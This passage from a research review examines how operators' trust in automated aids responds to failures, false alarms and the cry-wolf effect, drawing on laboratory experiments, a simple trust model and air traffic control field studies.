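Seeing the aid fail in training did not change how students handled its diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with little difference between the groups. The comparison of these commission errors is imperfect because everyone had by then seen the aid miss two faults in the test. Those misses did not stop most students from accepting the next diagnosis.

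In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, some participants met rare false diagnoses in training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Bahner and colleagues report that the first group checked diagnoses more thoroughly in the later test but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight. Manzey and colleagues note that about a fifth of the participants in that experiment still committed a commission error, so experiencing rare failures in training reduced careless acceptance but did not eliminate it.

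This is fairly encouraging for preventing disuse, because if distrust stays attached to the function that failed, a trainer can stage a missed alarm without making trainees doubt every diagnosis. The students who watched more closely weren't rejecting the aid's advice. They were less willing to assume that no alarm meant no fault, which was sensible given that the aid had missed two faults in ten. Still, Bahner and colleagues did not report how many correct diagnoses people rejected, and their sample of 23 people was too small to rule out a modest spread of distrust. They acknowledge that their result contrasts with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, which found that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system.

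More recent evidence supports the distinction between types of failure, though it comes from errors during use instead of training. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a simulated drone-monitoring task with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. The two kinds of error were made equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts. However, people complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this difference in behaviour.

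### A test one week later

The Berlin experiments tested people on the same day that they first used the aid, whereas a grid operator may go back to work days after a simulator session. Another process-control experiment tested people a week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair facility. For some it was always right, for others it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for the rest it sometimes missed them. In the three-hour test, all of them encountered both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault.

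People who had trained with the miss-prone version were very likely to go along with the automation when it misdiagnosed a fault. This fits the Berlin results but is a less welcome outcome. In training, that version had correctly diagnosed every fault it detected, so these people had good reason to believe its diagnoses, and its misses had given them no reason to stop. Their error was misuse, even though they had seen the automation fail.

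The different kinds of training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. Everyone met failures in the test, so people who had trained with the perfect version may have lost trust while the others' trust stayed low. The convergence therefore doesn't show that a few hours of work can correct the distrust left by training. It also doesn't show whether the groups ended up with too little trust in the tool, too much or about the right amount.

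To find out whether distrust from training corrects itself, researchers would need to have people train with a faulty aid and then work for a long time with one as reliable as the real tool, because a test full of failures can't show recovery. They would also need to track how often people reject correct diagnoses. If those rejections became rarer as people saw more correct diagnoses, that would be evidence of recovery.

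### Students and professionals

Manzey's and Bahner's participants were engineering students with a few hours of practice, and there appears to be no replication with professional control-room operators. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are more or less similar to the people who run such systems. They are more worried that participants had only hours in the laboratory to form habits that take months or years to form at work.

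Some evidence suggests that professionals are prone to the same misuse. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that both novices and experts follow automated aids too readily, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. The second Berlin experiment fits this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". All the students had been warned, but a fifth of those who saw no early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. Seeing a failure reduced the number, but two people who had seen one still followed the wrong diagnosis.

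Whether professionals would overreact to a failure in training is a separate question. Years of experience with a tool might make one bad simulator session seem unimportant. But people who are confident in their own judgement may overrule an aid with little reason. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors used correct advice less than lay people did, even without any failure training. The risk is probably greatest with a new tool, because an operator who first uses it in a simulator has no past experience of its good advice to weigh against the failures.

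Research on drone operation doesn't settle whether operators ignore reliable automation after seeing it fail. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* reports that more frequent and more severe failures reduced trust and performance, although some measures levelled off instead of getting steadily worse. But when automation fails more often, operators get less help and have more to do, so their performance can fall even if they use all the good advice they get. To tell whether they also ignored good advice, one would have to look at how they responded when the automation was working.

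## Why some failures are remembered and how long distrust lasts

In AutoCAMS, one false diagnosis lowered students' trust for two hours, and Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that failures affect trust more than correct advice does. Researchers have proposed that a failure lowers trust more when it is the first, the person expected the tool to be perfect, the task looks easy, or the error has serious consequences. An instructor who stages failures controls most of these factors, often without thinking about them. Too many staged failures would mislead even a trainee who gave every advisory equal weight, but the experiments below suggest that people give some advisories more weight than others.

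### Failures after a run of good advice

Much of this research goes back to a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply on trials 26 and 40, when the pump stopped responding accurately.

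*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) reviews the same data and reports that trust recovered promptly once the plant was working properly again. A failure that followed a reliable stretch lowered trust a lot, while one that followed other failures had little effect. When the automation kept failing trial after trial, trust began to rise, perhaps because participants had got used to a faulty system.

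This suggests that the first failure damages trust because it surprises people, and how much it surprises them depends on what they expected. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Psychologists call the belief behind this reaction the "perfect automation schema". Someone who thinks a machine either works or is broken will take one error as proof that it is broken, but would forgive a colleague for the same mistake.

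Sanchez tested directly whether the timing of errors matters. He had 120 younger and older adults keep a simulated farm vehicle on course for an hour while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. They could check the system by holding down the space bar to look out of the window, but the steering keys didn't work while they held it. Everyone met 11 errors in 240 events, so the system was about 95 per cent reliable for each person. The errors were spread over the hour for some people, all in the first half for others, and all in the second half for the rest.

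People who experienced the errors in the second half trusted the system least at the end. Those who experienced them in the first half then had 30 minutes without an error, and they ended with higher trust. The simplest explanation is that recent errors count for more and that trust recovers when they stop. Disappointed expectations could also explain the result, because the second-half group had half an hour of perfect performance before the first error. Sanchez raises this possibility, and his design can't separate the two explanations.

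People's behavior gives some support to the second explanation. In the second-half group, noticeably more people looked out of the window just after the first error than just before it. Sanchez found no such jump in the other groups. Many people in those groups had been checking from the first minute, so they apparently didn't expect the automation to be perfect and had less trust to lose. Sanchez calls this only partial evidence for a first-failure effect, which seems right, since each experimental group had only ten people.

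A trainee who has used a tool for weeks without seeing an error may therefore react more strongly to a staged failure than one who sees the tool fail on the first day. But the experienced trainee also has weeks of good advice from the tool to weigh against the failure. None of these experiments gave participants that much experience, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

### Errors on easy tasks

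Operators may blame bad luck when a contingency tool misjudges a complicated voltage problem, but if it raises an alert about a line they all know is out of service, they may wonder what else it gets wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, tested this reaction in a target-detection task. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

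In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail at easy tasks trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall as a result. The experiments come closer to demonstrating disuse than most research on trust because they measured what people did with the advice. They also suggest a plausible reason for the disuse, which is that people assume anything that fails at an easy task will be bad at a hard one. This assumption is sensible for people but often wrong for software, which can fail on an easy case because of a single database error.

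More recently, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

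The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The easy failures did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them. In an exploratory analysis, the type of error affected bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

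When the reward is 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants' bids were well below the value of the better tool and fairly close to the value of the worse one. Some of this gap is reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could do it well. Still, on these figures, people were more likely to undervalue a good tool than to overreact to a few extra errors.

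The two sets of results may not conflict. Madhavan and colleagues' participants were looking for the targets themselves, so they could see that the aid had missed something obvious. Anthis and colleagues' participants watched someone else's attempts, and "easy" meant only that the diagram had fewer parts. The errors in that study also followed a pattern that was simple to learn, and the researchers suggest that people may tolerate a tool with odd weaknesses as long as they can predict them. A grid operator who spots an alert about a dead line is more like Madhavan's participants, so the older result is probably more relevant here.

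The cause of an error might also affect how forgiving people are. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked participants to decide whether to close a school, using an automated snowfall forecast that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment, with 208 people, the errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather. In another, with 163, the algorithm had miscalculated, and some participants could see raw data that didn't match its forecast. Final trust was lower in the second experiment, but people depended on the forecasts about equally in both. Because the experiments used separate samples, even the difference in trust is weak evidence. Participants overestimated how often the more reliable forecast was wrong, and their decisions were less accurate than if they had followed it.

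### Errors that cost something

Yang and colleagues measured how much each piece of advice changed trust. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then asked them which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. Participants chose, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and chose again. They then saw whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

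| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it. Trust fell further when people abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice than when they kept their answer, although the aid's mistake was the same in both cases. People were judging the aid partly by the outcome. If operators do the same, a staged error that ends in a simulated blackout will reduce trainees' trust in the tool more than an error they catch in time.

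The table also provides evidence on the easy-error effect. If people resent errors on things they can do themselves, wrong advice should have hurt trust more when their first answer was right. When the final answer was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the first answer had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong, which is only marginal evidence of a difference.

Correct advice raised trust most when it prevented a mistake and least when it agreed with what the person already thought. Experienced operators who are usually right will mostly get advice that agrees with them, so they may be slow to regain trust in the tool even if it never errs again. Trust rose even when people ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong, provided they found out afterwards that the aid had been right. People can easily find this out in a memory test, but operators often can't after a contingency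 alert.

The consequences of an error in a person's ordinary work may matter too. In a separate experiment, Sanchez gave the same task, with the errors spread over the hour, to people who had driven farm vehicles. These farmers rated the system just as trustworthy and reliable as the younger non-farmers did, but they checked its alarms more often. In one group, the system's errors were all misses until the last two minutes, so every alarm before then was true. Most of the non-farmers in that group came to act on alarms without checking them, while at least 70 per cent of the farmers kept checking for the whole hour.

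Sanchez suggests that a collision means something different to farmers because it can disable an expensive machine at harvest time. He also suggests that farmers are used to equipment that seldom errs unless it is permanently damaged, so they may have taken any error as a sign that the system was broken. Either explanation could apply to grid operators. But the farmers were also older than the comparison group, and there were only about ten of them in each condition. Their checking may not have been disuse, since a look out of the window took less than a second on average. The result is useful because misses had left people suspicious of alarms, whereas in Bahner and colleagues' experiment distrust seemed to stay with the function that had failed.

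### When a bad tool becomes a good one

A trainee who goes from a session full of staged failures to a reliable tool at work sees the automation's advice suddenly improve. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Participants saw a grid of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and said which colour covered more of it. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. An automated aid gave its answer beforehand. The cover story cast participants as geologists testing soil at different sites, and the instructions warned that the aid's accuracy could vary from site to site. Participants did 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust every ten trials.

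| Group | Aid's reliability in each block | What happened to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Started at 100%** (45 people) | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50% | High at first, then fell after a delay |
| **Started at 50%** (53 people) | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | Fell throughout |
| **Started at 70%** (49 people) | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100% | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off |

The group that started at 50 per cent never regained its trust, even during the final 50 recommendations, which were all correct. In the group that started at 100 per cent, trust rose slightly during its perfect block. The aid was equally good in both cases, so the difference must come from what people had experienced before or had stopped noticing.

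The group starting at 70 per cent is harder to interpret. The researchers recruited it later for a second experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups, and it got 150 perfect trials where the 50 per cent group got 50. The extra perfect trials can't be the whole explanation, because the 70 per cent group's trust was already rising as the aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent, while the 50 per cent group's trust fell over the same range. Oddly, the 70 per cent group reported less trust in its first block than the 50 per cent group did, so a bad start is not simply a matter of low early ratings.

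The most likely cause is that nobody told participants whether they or the aid had been right. Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the work was done, suggests on its website that people who had dismissed the aid stopped checking whether it was reliable, so they could not learn that it had improved. The self-confidence ratings fit this account, because trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were confident in their own answers, which were all they had to judge it against.

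An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so people are right to ignore it. Ignoring it becomes a mistake once it improves, but the trust ratings don't show that people kept ignoring it. In the group whose aid started at 50 per cent, accuracy rose as the aid improved, which suggests that participants used its advice on at least some trials even as they reported trusting it less and less.

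The 70 per cent group shows the opposite mismatch. Its trust recovered, but its accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 per cent in every block. The aid was always right in the last three blocks, so any wrong answer there meant that the participant had gone against correct advice. Participants still did this about one time in six, even though they said they trusted the aid more. Some of these errors may have been slips of the mouse, but it is unlikely that all were. This is the clearest evidence of disuse in Rittenberg and colleagues' results.

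### A simple model of unequal weights

The following simple model only illustrates what happens if failures affect trust more than successes do. Let T be an operator's trust, from 0 to 1. Each correct advisory raises T by a(1 − T), a fraction a of the gap between T and full trust. Each failure lowers T by bT, a fraction b of the current trust.

If the tool has reliability r, an average advisory adds ra(1 − T) and subtracts (1 − r)bT. Trust stops drifting up or down when these are equal, which happens at

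T = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

Suppose each correct advisory closes 5 per cent of the gap between current trust and full trust (a = 0.05), and each failure removes 40 per cent of current trust (b = 0.4). Trust then settles near 0.86 for a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time and near 0.23 for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. An operator who moves from the less reliable tool to the more reliable one needs about 34 correct advisories in a row for trust to rise from 0.23 to 0.86. The more reliable tool has only about an even chance of producing such a run, and an error near the end would undo most of the progress. A single failure at 0.86 lowers trust to 0.52, and recovery takes 25 correct advisories in a row.

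In the half-day session described earlier, four of the 20 advisories are wrong. With the same numbers, a trainee who arrives with trust of 0.8 leaves with about 0.61 if the four failures come first and 0.12 if they come last. Early failures do less damage because they leave more time for trust to recover; the model has no separate rule for recent events. This result agrees with Sanchez's finding that people trusted the system least when its errors came late.

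The severity of this effect depends almost entirely on b, and Yang and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller value. At a trust rating of about 70, their average changes correspond to an a of roughly 0.05 and a b of roughly 0.06. With those values, the model predicts trust of 0.66 for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and 0.88 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Their participants ended at 57 and 82 out of 100, which is a decent fit for such a crude model. With a b of 0.06, the half-day session does little harm, since the trainee leaves with trust of 0.83 if the failures come first and 0.71 if they come last.

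The smaller value comes from people who saw four to twelve errors in 40 trials and had been told that the aid was imperfect. A rare and unexpected failure probably reduces trust more, as the sharp drops Lee and Moray found suggest. If so, b varies with how surprised the person is.

The model also can't reproduce the rise in trust that Lee and Moray saw while the automation was still failing. It predicts that trust among Rittenberg's 50 per cent group would have climbed above 0.9 during the final perfect block, but trust kept falling. The model assumes that people notice each success, and those participants often couldn't tell when one had occurred.

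### From trust ratings to months of work

Most of these results are about what people say, and trust ratings are an uncertain guide to what they do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, describes trust as guiding reliance on automation without fully determining it. Short cites a meta-analysis in which changes in a tool's reliability affected trust about twice as much as they affected reliance. If that ratio holds in control rooms, a training session could badly damage an operator's opinion of a tool but reduce their use of it less.

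Trust can also recover before behaviour does, as it did in Rittenberg's 70 per cent group and among the older adults in Sanchez's experiment who encountered all the errors in the first half-hour. At the end, those older adults rated the system highly for reliability, but many were still checking it. Short also cites evidence that trust predicts dependence less well when people are busy. A trainer who asks operators in a quiet classroom whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about what they will do with its alerts during a storm.

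The other large objection is that these experiments were short and mostly used students or members of the public. Yang's 40 trials took about nine minutes, Sanchez's experiment lasted an hour, and even Lee and Moray's took only three days. Over months, an operator forgets some failures, hears colleagues retell others, and may find that an update has fixed the fault they remember. These influences could make distrust fade faster or last longer than in a laboratory, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

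Operators can also work for months without getting much experience with the tool. In the model with b = 0.4, a trainee who leaves the simulator with trust of 0.12 needs 29 correct advisories in a row to get back to 0.8. That takes most of a shift at five advisories an hour, but more than half a year at one a week. Both figures assume that the operator finds out each time that the tool was right, which rarely happens with contingency alerts.

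## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Operators can also learn to distrust a tool from using it at work. If the event it detects is rare, most of its alerts may be false even though it seldom makes a mistake. People who keep getting false alarms may then respond late to true ones, or not at all. Experimenters can produce this cry-wolf effect fairly easily, but researchers who looked for it among working air traffic controllers found no sign of it. The difference probably comes from how often the alerts were true and how easily people could check them.

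### Why a good tool can give mostly false alerts

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are true. It depends on the tool's hit rate h (the share of real events that trigger an alert), its false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless cases that trigger one) and the event rate e (how often the event occurs). In N cases, the event occurs eN times and the tool gives heN true alerts. The other (1 − e)N cases are harmless and produce f(1 − e)N false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

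positive predictive value = he / (he + f(1 − e)).

Take a contingency tool that catches 95 per cent of real overloads and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases. If 1 per cent of cases are real overloads, 10,000 cases would turn out like this:

| | Real overload | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts (16 per cent) are true. The tool is still right in 95 per cent of all cases, and in 99.95 per cent of the cases it doesn't flag. But harmless cases outnumber real overloads by 99 to 1, so false alerts outnumber true ones by about five to one, even though the tool flags nearly all of the overloads and only a small share of the harmless cases.

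Catching every overload would raise the positive predictive value only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent, but if designers do this by moving the alert threshold, the tool will miss more overloads. Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

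The share of a tool's alerts that are true depends on how often the event occurs. With the same tool, 2 per cent of alerts are true if one case in 1,000 is a real overload, and 68 per cent are true if one case in ten is. Overloads are more likely in a storm, so an operator who has learned on quiet days that alerts are usually false may still expect them to be false then, even though most of them are true.

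Operators experience alerts as a sequence rather than as a percentage. If 16 per cent of alerts are true and each is independent of the last, there is a 17 per cent chance that the next ten will all be false. Such a run would be frustrating, but it isn't a good reason to ignore the eleventh alert. If the costs are the same as in the earlier redispatch example, a 16 per cent chance of a real overload is far above the threshold for acting.

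### Compliance and reliance

False alarms should reduce compliance because they give operators reason to doubt the next alert. Misses should instead reduce reliance, since operators have reason to doubt that the tool's silence means nothing is wrong.

The two losses also affect operators' behavior differently. An operator who complies less responds late to alerts or dismisses them, while one who relies less keeps checking the raw readings when nothing is wrong and does worse at other work.

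Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

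| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **True alerts that students agreed with** | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| **Average response time to a true alert** | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms slowed students' responses to true alerts by more than a second, probably because they looked at the gauge before pressing the key. Since 32 of the 72 alerts were false, looking first was sensible and doesn't count as disuse. But these students were also worse than the unaided group at telling real failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04, compared with 3.03), and they wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

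False alarms also reduced reliance, although the aid in that group never missed a failure and the students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Even before any alert, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole tool as error-prone. Alternatively, the extra alerts may simply have disrupted the tracking. With about eight people in each group, the experiment is too small to show which explanation is right.

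Other results are mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a similar tracking task while watching for nearby aircraft. The alerting tool was right 75 per cent of the time in both experiments, but it gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. With more false alarms, pilots complied less, as expected, but their tracking improved. This may be partly because the tool also missed fewer conflicts. The false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment described earlier had no such advantage over the perfect aid.

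Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, also tested whether the two responses are independent, and later researchers count their results as evidence that false alarms affect both. Jackson and colleagues' drone-monitoring results, described earlier, suggest separate effects. On balance, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, but a great many false alarms can reduce both.

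### Matching responses to the odds

Researchers usually cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's work on false alarms in the early 1980s for the cry-wolf effect. Later experimenters measured the effect in tasks closer to control-room work, where answering an alarm takes time away from other work.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports how people responded to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching, so people ignored more alarms when fewer were true. About 10 per cent answered all of the alarms or none.

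Matching is hard to justify if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a share p of alarms is true and a person answers a share s of them at random. The average cost per alarm is

s(1 − p) × C_false + (1 − s)p × C_miss

where C_false and C_miss are the costs of the two errors, as before. This changes in a straight line as s goes from 0 to 1, so the cheapest choice is always at one end, except when the two ends cost the same. The person should answer everything or nothing. Someone who answers a quarter of alarms that are true a quarter of the time makes the right decision in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for someone who ignores them all. The matcher also ignores three-quarters of the true alarms. With the contingency tool described above, an operator who matched would ignore about 80 of the 95 real overloads.

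Getty and colleagues found mostly quick responses when at least 39 per cent of warnings were true, but a clear shift to slow ones when only 25 per cent were. Response times therefore need not rise steadily as the share of true warnings falls.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. In every group, the system caught 80 per cent of bad containers and gave false alarms for 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied the proportion of bad containers between groups so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the system's actual figures.

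In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people answered nearly all of the alarms. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. All-or-nothing responses were much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found. The group with 10 per cent true alarms answered only about 16 per cent of all alarms by the second half of the session.

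This is a strong cry-wolf effect, but ignoring the alarms may have been reasonable. Participants gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, whichever way they erred. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them all earned the most points and left more time for the arithmetic, so participants who answered some of them gave up points. The same behaviour would be disuse on a grid where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

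### What happens when people can check

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants look at a heat image of the container before deciding. The image always showed the right answer, but the check took about eight seconds and stopped them from doing the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people for whom 10 or 30 per cent of alarms were true, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second part of the session, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. People checked most alarms instead, so 98 per cent of their decisions were correct when one alarm in ten was true. When nine in ten were true, people often acted without checking, and 87 per cent of their decisions were correct.

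The researchers had expected people to skip the check whenever an alarm was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. Participants accepted a 10 per cent risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10 per cent risk of ignoring a true one, even though both errors lost them the same number of points. This bias against disuse may have arisen because the cover story about a chemical plant made them safety-minded, or because people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following an alarm than for ignoring one.

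The checking took time away from other work. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, people completed an average of 60.5 supply orders, about a fifth fewer than the 74.7 in the first experiment. Checks on the grid can take much longer. If an operator spends five minutes on each of the 590 alerts in the contingency example, the checks take 49 hours in total, or about half an hour for every real overload. No control room could keep checking every alert by hand at that rate for long, so it would have to automate some of the checks or improve the tool.

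Making the check longer had little effect. In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and people in every group checked slightly less, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Extra work had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where participants also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. When one alarm in ten was true, participants left most alarms unanswered, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. When three in ten were true, checking was still the most common response.

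These results suggest that raw data protect people from the cry-wolf effect only when they have time to check the data. This is worrying for storms, when operators are busiest and more frequent events make a larger share of alerts true.

Designers can reduce the need for checks by making alerts that are probably correct look different from doubtful ones. Manzey and colleagues recommend such graded alarms for situations where people have no other information, citing work in which the alarms improved decisions. However, Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from using three alert levels instead of two. In dangerous situations where operators cannot check alarms, Manzey and colleagues would require them to respond to every one.

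### Air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller's radar system projects each aircraft's path a short way ahead. It gives a conflict alert if two aircraft seem likely to come too close and an altitude warning if one seems likely to fly too low. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had become worried about how controllers responded to these alerts. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2006) cites 11 accidents, one a mid-air collision and ten in which aircraft apparently flew into terrain while under their pilots' control.

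Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, asked for a study the same year. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said. The alerts came from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They counted a controller as responding if the controller gave a relevant message to a pilot or another controller.

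| | En route | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Conflict alerts with no response** | 62% of 231 | 44% of 376 |
| **Altitude warnings with no response** | 91% of 46 | 61% of 132 |
| **Conflict alerts estimated to be unnecessary** | 87% | 81% |
| **Altitude warnings estimated to be unnecessary** | 97% | 87% |

None of these cases involved an operational error, in which an aircraft comes closer to another aircraft or an obstacle than the rules allow. Many alerts concerned military or training flights whose movements controllers had arranged beforehand, and about a third of conflict alerts ended too quickly for any response to have taken effect. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had usually seen it before the alert, since 67 per cent of the aircraft involved had already got the response by then.

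The estimates of unnecessary alerts seem to combine alerts that got no response with alerts that came after one. For en route conflict alerts, 62 per cent got no response and another 25 per cent (67 per cent of the remaining 38) came after a response, for a total of 87 per cent. These are nuisance alerts in a broad sense, but most were correct by the system's own rules, so the figure doesn't mean that 87 per cent were false. It also includes alerts that arrived while a controller was already turning an aircraft, which might still be reassuring. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same researchers, put the unnecessary share at only 62 per cent en route and 44 per cent in terminal facilities, the same as the shares that got no response.

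The recordings can't establish that the missing responses were a cry-wolf effect, because a controller who looked at the radar, saw that the aircraft would pass safely and said nothing left the same record as one who had stopped paying attention. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that frequent nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but they base the warning on research in other fields. They also cite a finding that people do better without an aid that is less than 70 per cent reliable, and they apply it to a set of alerts of which more than 80 per cent are nuisances. That comparison is unsound because reliability and the share of useful alerts are different measures; the contingency tool in the earlier example is 95 per cent accurate, yet 84 per cent of its alerts are false.

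The researchers found no operational errors after any of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings in a larger sample, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If those alerts were typical and independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 700. Errors that rare could still cause accidents in a system that gives many thousands of alerts. The NTSB's accident cases show that controllers sometimes fail to respond when it matters. But investigators selected those cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often this happens or whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

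Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested for the cry-wolf effect more directly. They used recorded flight paths to work out which of 495 conflict alerts were true. Forty-five per cent were false, with rates between 28 and 58 per cent at different centres. If false alarms made controllers careless, centres with more of them should have left more true alerts unanswered or responded to them later. Those centres did leave more alerts unanswered overall, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. As in the FAA study, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

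This study is the best field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect because it separates true alerts from false ones. However, it compares only a few centres, which could also differ in traffic, staffing and local practice. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports five centres and 497 alerts, 47 per cent of them false. The study may not be fully independent of the FAA's analysis, because Christopher Wickens had commented on that analysis and both used five en route centres.

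The result is also more consistent with the experiments than it first appears. At each centre, between 42 and 72 per cent of the alerts were true. Getty and colleagues saw quick responses at 39 per cent and above, and the strongest effects in the chemical-plant experiments came when only 10 or 30 per cent of alarms were true. The controllers could also check an alert on their radar screen, and they were already looking for conflicts. Based on the experiments, one would expect little or no cry-wolf effect under those conditions.

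When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but were less likely to act on the alerts they received. These seem to have been the cases where their own judgement was weakest.

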